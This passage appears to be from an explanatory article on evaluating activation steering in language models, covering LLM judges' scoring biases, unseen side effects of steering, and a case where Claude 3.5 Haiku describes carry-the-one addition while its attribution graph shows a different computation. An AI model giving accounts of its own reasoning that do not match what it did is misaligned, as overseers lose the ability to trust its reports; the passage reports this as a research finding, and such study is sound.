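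If the rhyme experiments were run on a model like this, it could fill in "rabbit" before the rest of the line, and the choice would be visible in the unfinished text. A researcher would still have to find out whether the model had chosen the word earlier, while its place was blank.

### Language models as judges

Checking whether a line ends in "green" requires no judgement, but deciding whether a reply is about political events does. Researchers usually have a language model judge the replies, because they have thousands to score.

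A judge can give too much credit for a brief mention of a concept. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses a rubric based on AxBench's, which gives a reply 1 point for only mentioning the concept and 2 for clearly incorporating it. Under AxBench's formula, a fluent reply that follows the instruction and mentions the concept once would score 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5 out of 2, far above the average for prompting. A feature that makes a model insert one word could therefore seem to represent a whole topic.

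A judge can also detect the target behaviour in text that makes no sense. In an example from *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), researchers steered Gemma 2 towards accepting changes to itself, then asked whether it would mind being changed to write in the style of a particular book. With moderate steering, it agreed fluently and scored the maximum of +5 for agreeing. With steering five times as strong, the reply was degenerate and scored 0 for fluency, but the judge still gave it +3 for agreeing. The researchers therefore use fluency to filter the results.

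The judge also scores some replies too low. Jørgensen and Hansen found several that matched a feature's label, or came close, but got 0 for the concept. They also had students rate some of the texts, and the students tended to give higher scores than the judge on some criteria. The trial was too small to show whether the judge favours particular steering methods.

Two studies compared judges with people more directly. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a judge sorted replies into normal, related to the concept, and corrupted, and its labels matched human labels 94 percent of the time. This shows that the judge can apply its instructions, but the human annotator used the same definitions, so the check doesn't test whether those definitions are good. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), raters assessed about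 1,200 cases, and the judge did better on whether the concept was present (0.78) than on fluency (0.62). The weaker result on fluency is a concern because researchers rely on the fluency score to detect damage from steering.

Holding back some of the instructions, as Wu and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem. They used the same judge to choose the steering strength and to measure the result, so a strength that exploits one of the judge's biases would probably score well on new instructions too. The tree experiment had the same weakness, because one segmentation network was used both to select the tree units and to count the trees.

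### Damage that the text does not show

Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage". In AxBench, models followed instructions less well as the steering became stronger, whichever method the researchers used. A reader can notice this by comparing a reply with its instruction, but other damage may not show in any single reply. If steering a model towards baseball also made it worse at arithmetic, a reader couldn't tell from a fluent paragraph about baseball.

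*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) therefore measures effects on capabilities, safety and reliability as well as on language. In the two models it examines, any method that changes activations and steered more effectively than prompting also caused more side effects overall. The 2026 study of effectiveness and fluency, however, finds that prompting is better at adding a concept but worse at removing one.

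*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were common and often asymmetrical. For example, steering towards one behaviour might strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23 percent of these effects. A direction may therefore change several behaviours besides the one it is named after, and a researcher who tests only that one would have no reason to doubt the name.

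Text can also omit the steps that produced it. In the carrot poem, features for the alternative "habit" were active at the line break, but the finished line doesn't show this. The researchers found it only by looking inside the model.

A model's own explanation may not help. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had correctly added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. Their attribution graph instead showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the sum, and the other found its last digit using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

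The answer is 95 by either method, so readers can't tell from it which one the model used. The researchers learned more by intervening on the model as it processed text with no obvious connection to arithmetic. The same feature was active when the model completed the year in an academic citation, apparently by adding the journal's volume number to the year before it was founded. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.
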